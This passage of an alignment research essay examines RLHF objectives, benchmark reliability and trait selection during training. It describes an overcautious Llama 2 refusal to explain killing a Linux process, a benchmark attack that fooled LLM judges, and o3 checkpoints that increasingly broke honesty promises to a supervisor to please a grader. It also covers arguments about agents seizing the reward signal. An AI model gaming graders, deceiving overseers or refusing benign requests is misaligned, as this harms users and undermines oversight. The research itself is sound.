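Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* calls this kind of problem "objective mismatch", a term from robotics-style reinforcement learning, where an agent may learn an accurate model of its surroundings that isn't the most useful one for its task. In RLHF, developers optimize the reward model, the policy and the evaluation separately and assume that a gain in one carries over to the others. The paper notes that reward models usually agree with held-out human preferences only 60 to 75% of the time,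 yet practitioners still treat rising reward as a sign of a better model. One example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it confused stopping a program with killing a living creature.

### What the benchmarks measured

Researchers have mostly evaluated preference methods by chat win rates, with another language model picking the winner. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that such scores can be unreliable. They built a "null model" that gives the same answer to every question. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 86.5%, and it scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for the DPO model in the automated search for losses.

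The constant answer was an attack that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions so that the judge would misread what it was comparing. The researchers refined part of the text by automated search. Ordinary DPO training on a fixed dataset is unlikely to find such a text, so the result doesn't mean that published gains are fake. Still, it shows that a high win rate is not enough to establish that a model answers questions well, especially if the model's training rewards whatever a similar judge prefers.

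Tests described as measuring safety have a different weakness, which is that a developer could improve several of the scores just by training a larger model. For *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single score for general capability and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

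This correlation makes a benchmark poor evidence for a particular alignment method unless the comparison holds general capability fixed. The benchmark may still be useful, since a more capable model may really be more truthful. The tuned comparisons of preference losses start from the same model, which helps control for capability. But they mainly measure summary preferences, chat win rates and mathematics scores, so similar results for two losses are little evidence that they produce equally honest models.

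### Pleasing the grader

Since then, some researchers have turned from scores to the habits that training creates. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to pursue whatever they think their grader rewards. In training, such a model can behave identically to one that does what its developers want. Their behavior differs only if the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

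The researchers created such conflicts by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Model from OpenAI's o3 training run | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
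|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Both versions came from a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. The late model might simply absorb documents more readily, so Højmark and colleagues tested this with trivial preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the model became more likely to side with the grader, on average across 14 evaluations, while its preference between two non-grader authorities changed comparatively little.

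The study covers one training run from one company. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the same effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so this result doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is a reason not to assume that every run produces reward-seeking.

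A proof that two losses are equivalent cannot show whether a model has learned to satisfy its grader or to do what its developers intend. Two networks that differ in this way can still give the same probabilities on every training prompt, and then they have the same DPO loss and the same expected reward. They may behave quite differently on new prompts.

### Why traits spread

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces "trait selection decomposition", a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

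A simple count makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one can be reinforced about 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 100 kinds, the figure for each trick falls to about 10, but the habit can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same argument without numbers.

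An earlier mathematical version is *Physics of RL*, a forum post on which van der Weij gave feedback. In its simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win if the training tasks were more diverse, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred between tasks at least as well as specialized skills. The post describes its equations as resembling "classic replicator dynamics". Its assumptions are strong. A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic transfers widely without being reward-seeking, so diversity may favor useful general skills just as much.

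The mathematics of trait selection does have older roots. A month before the Apollo paper, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how any trait changes during training and recognized it, "surprisingly", as the Price equation. George Price had published it in 1970 to describe evolution by natural selection. Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly a response shows the trait, and let $\omega(y)$ be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ is 1, so

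$$\Delta\,\mathbb E[s]=\mathbb E[\omega s]-\mathbb E[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

The full equation has another term for traits whose score changes even when the response stays the same, such as a pattern in the network's internal activity. That term is zero for traits of the text itself.

Suppose that responses B and C in the running example open with a compliment and A doesn't, and that compliments don't affect the reward model's score. Tilting the policy multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43. The covariance between these multipliers and the presence of a compliment is 0.32, so the share of responses with a compliment rises from 40% to 72%. Soubki and colleagues call this "hitchhiking", because the trait spreads along with whatever earned the reward.

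Some results that looked separate are also special cases of the equation. If the trait is human value, a small exponentiated-gradient step gives the formula $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,u)$ above. If the trait is whether a response belongs to a particular type, the same step gives the replicator equation. If the update is success conditioning, where $\omega=r/\bar r$, and the trait is the reward itself, the relative gain is $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\bar r^2$, the improvement formula that Russo proved in 2026. This last case is related to Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930.

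The replicator equation was also familiar in reinforcement learning. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi list it among the traditional tools for analyzing agents that learn together. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy version of the equation for language models trained on verifiable rewards.

Because the Price equation is an identity, it holds for every training algorithm, and any correct account of a fixed trait, including trait selection decomposition, must agree with it. An experiment can therefore test only whether researchers can estimate its terms well enough. Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, sometimes a wrong one, and rewarded only correct answers. They tracked how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model, and the estimated covariances closely matched the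 measured change in this influence. But $\omega$ requires the probabilities after the update, so the formula can explain a change but not forecast it. Forecasting requires a theory of how an update on one prompt affects the others. Trait selection decomposition would improve on the 1970 equation if it can attribute changes to particular pressures and predict the effect of diversity.

Developers can't yet rely on such theories to show that a model is safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A low rating could reflect limited capabilities as well as good alignment. To the extent that it reflects limited capabilities, a post-training method that makes models more capable but no better aligned increases the risk.

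### What a label implies about risk

Names also affect which dangers people look for. A researcher who calls KL-regularized training "reward maximization" will worry that the policy will exploit every flaw in the reward to the extreme. One who calls it "Bayesian updating" will look at the reference policy instead, because an update can only redistribute probability among responses that the prior already allows. The risk is the same under either name, because both descriptions have the same optimum.

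Under the formula, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $Z(x)\ge1$, and the tilted policy can make any kind of response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. At $\beta=0.1$ this factor is about 22,000, so a behavior that the reference policy shows once in a million responses can reach at most 2.2%. At $\beta=0.05$ the factor is about 485 million, and the limit no longer constrains that behavior. Any reassurance from the word "Bayesian" therefore depends on $\beta$, and many recent developers have set it to zero, which removes the KL penalty and the limit.

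Arguments about AI risk can depend on what "reinforcement learning" refers to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that a reinforcement-learning agent's final goal is to maximize future reward, so a sophisticated one might take control of the reward signal. Alex Turner rejected this reasoning in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), arguing that reward is a tool for shaping the network and that the trained network need not have reward as its goal.

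In the comments, a critic objected that arguments from before 2017 couldn't have been about PPO, which didn't exist yet. A defender of Turner replied that PPO is a modified form of REINFORCE, which was published 22 years before Bostrom's book, and that reward already multiplied the size of each update in REINFORCE. The critic answered that Bostrom had described a different kind of algorithm, which gradually builds an estimate of how good each situation is. Another participant thought that researchers had understood reward as a multiplier by 2016 or so, and that the real mistake was inferring "this policy is optimal for reward" from "training optimized this policy for reward".

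The defender was right about the lineage, since GRPO and its relatives use reward as a weight on the gradient, and the critic was right that Bostrom had other algorithms in mind. But neither point determines how a trained network behaves. Even if reward only multiplies updates, those updates can produce a model that reasons about its grader, as the late o3 model often did.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that poor vocabulary is holding back alignment research, and that better terms might correspond more closely to how training changes a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers one such vocabulary, describing patterns of computation that start with some prior likelihood and gain influence when they lead to behavior that training reinforces. "Bayesian updating" and "reward maximization" describe where training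 is supposed to end, while the Price equation and the o3 measurements concern what happens during training, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about risk.

### When a re-derivation is an advance

A method that turns out to share its formula with an older one can still be real progress, and four questions help assess it. Did the new derivation produce a result or capability that people didn't already have? Does the method keep its advantage when the older one is set up correctly and tuned equally well? Can readers tell from the paper how exact the correspondence is? If the paper makes a claim about alignment, did behavior improve in a way that the training reward didn't measure directly?

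| Question | Relative trajectory balance | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| New result or capability? | Yes, for training large diffusion models | Yes, on problems the model rarely solves |
| Survives a fair comparison? | Claimed accuracy advantage did not | Yes, in its own experiments |
| Correspondence clear? | No | Partly |
| Better alignment? | Not tested | Not tested |

Relative trajectory balance is a useful adaptation of Trust-PCL, but its loss function was not an advance. The later proof that the two are equivalent was an advance by these standards, because it showed that the comparison with REINFORCE was faulty.

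MaxRL's objective was not new, but its experiments showed an advantage when correct answers are rare. They did not test whether MaxRL makes models more honest or less inclined to please a grader.

Højmark and colleagues' method could supply the missing evidence. A researcher could train some copies of a model with GRPO and others with MaxRL on the same tasks and rewards, stop training at the same level of capability, and measure how strongly each copy sides with its grader.
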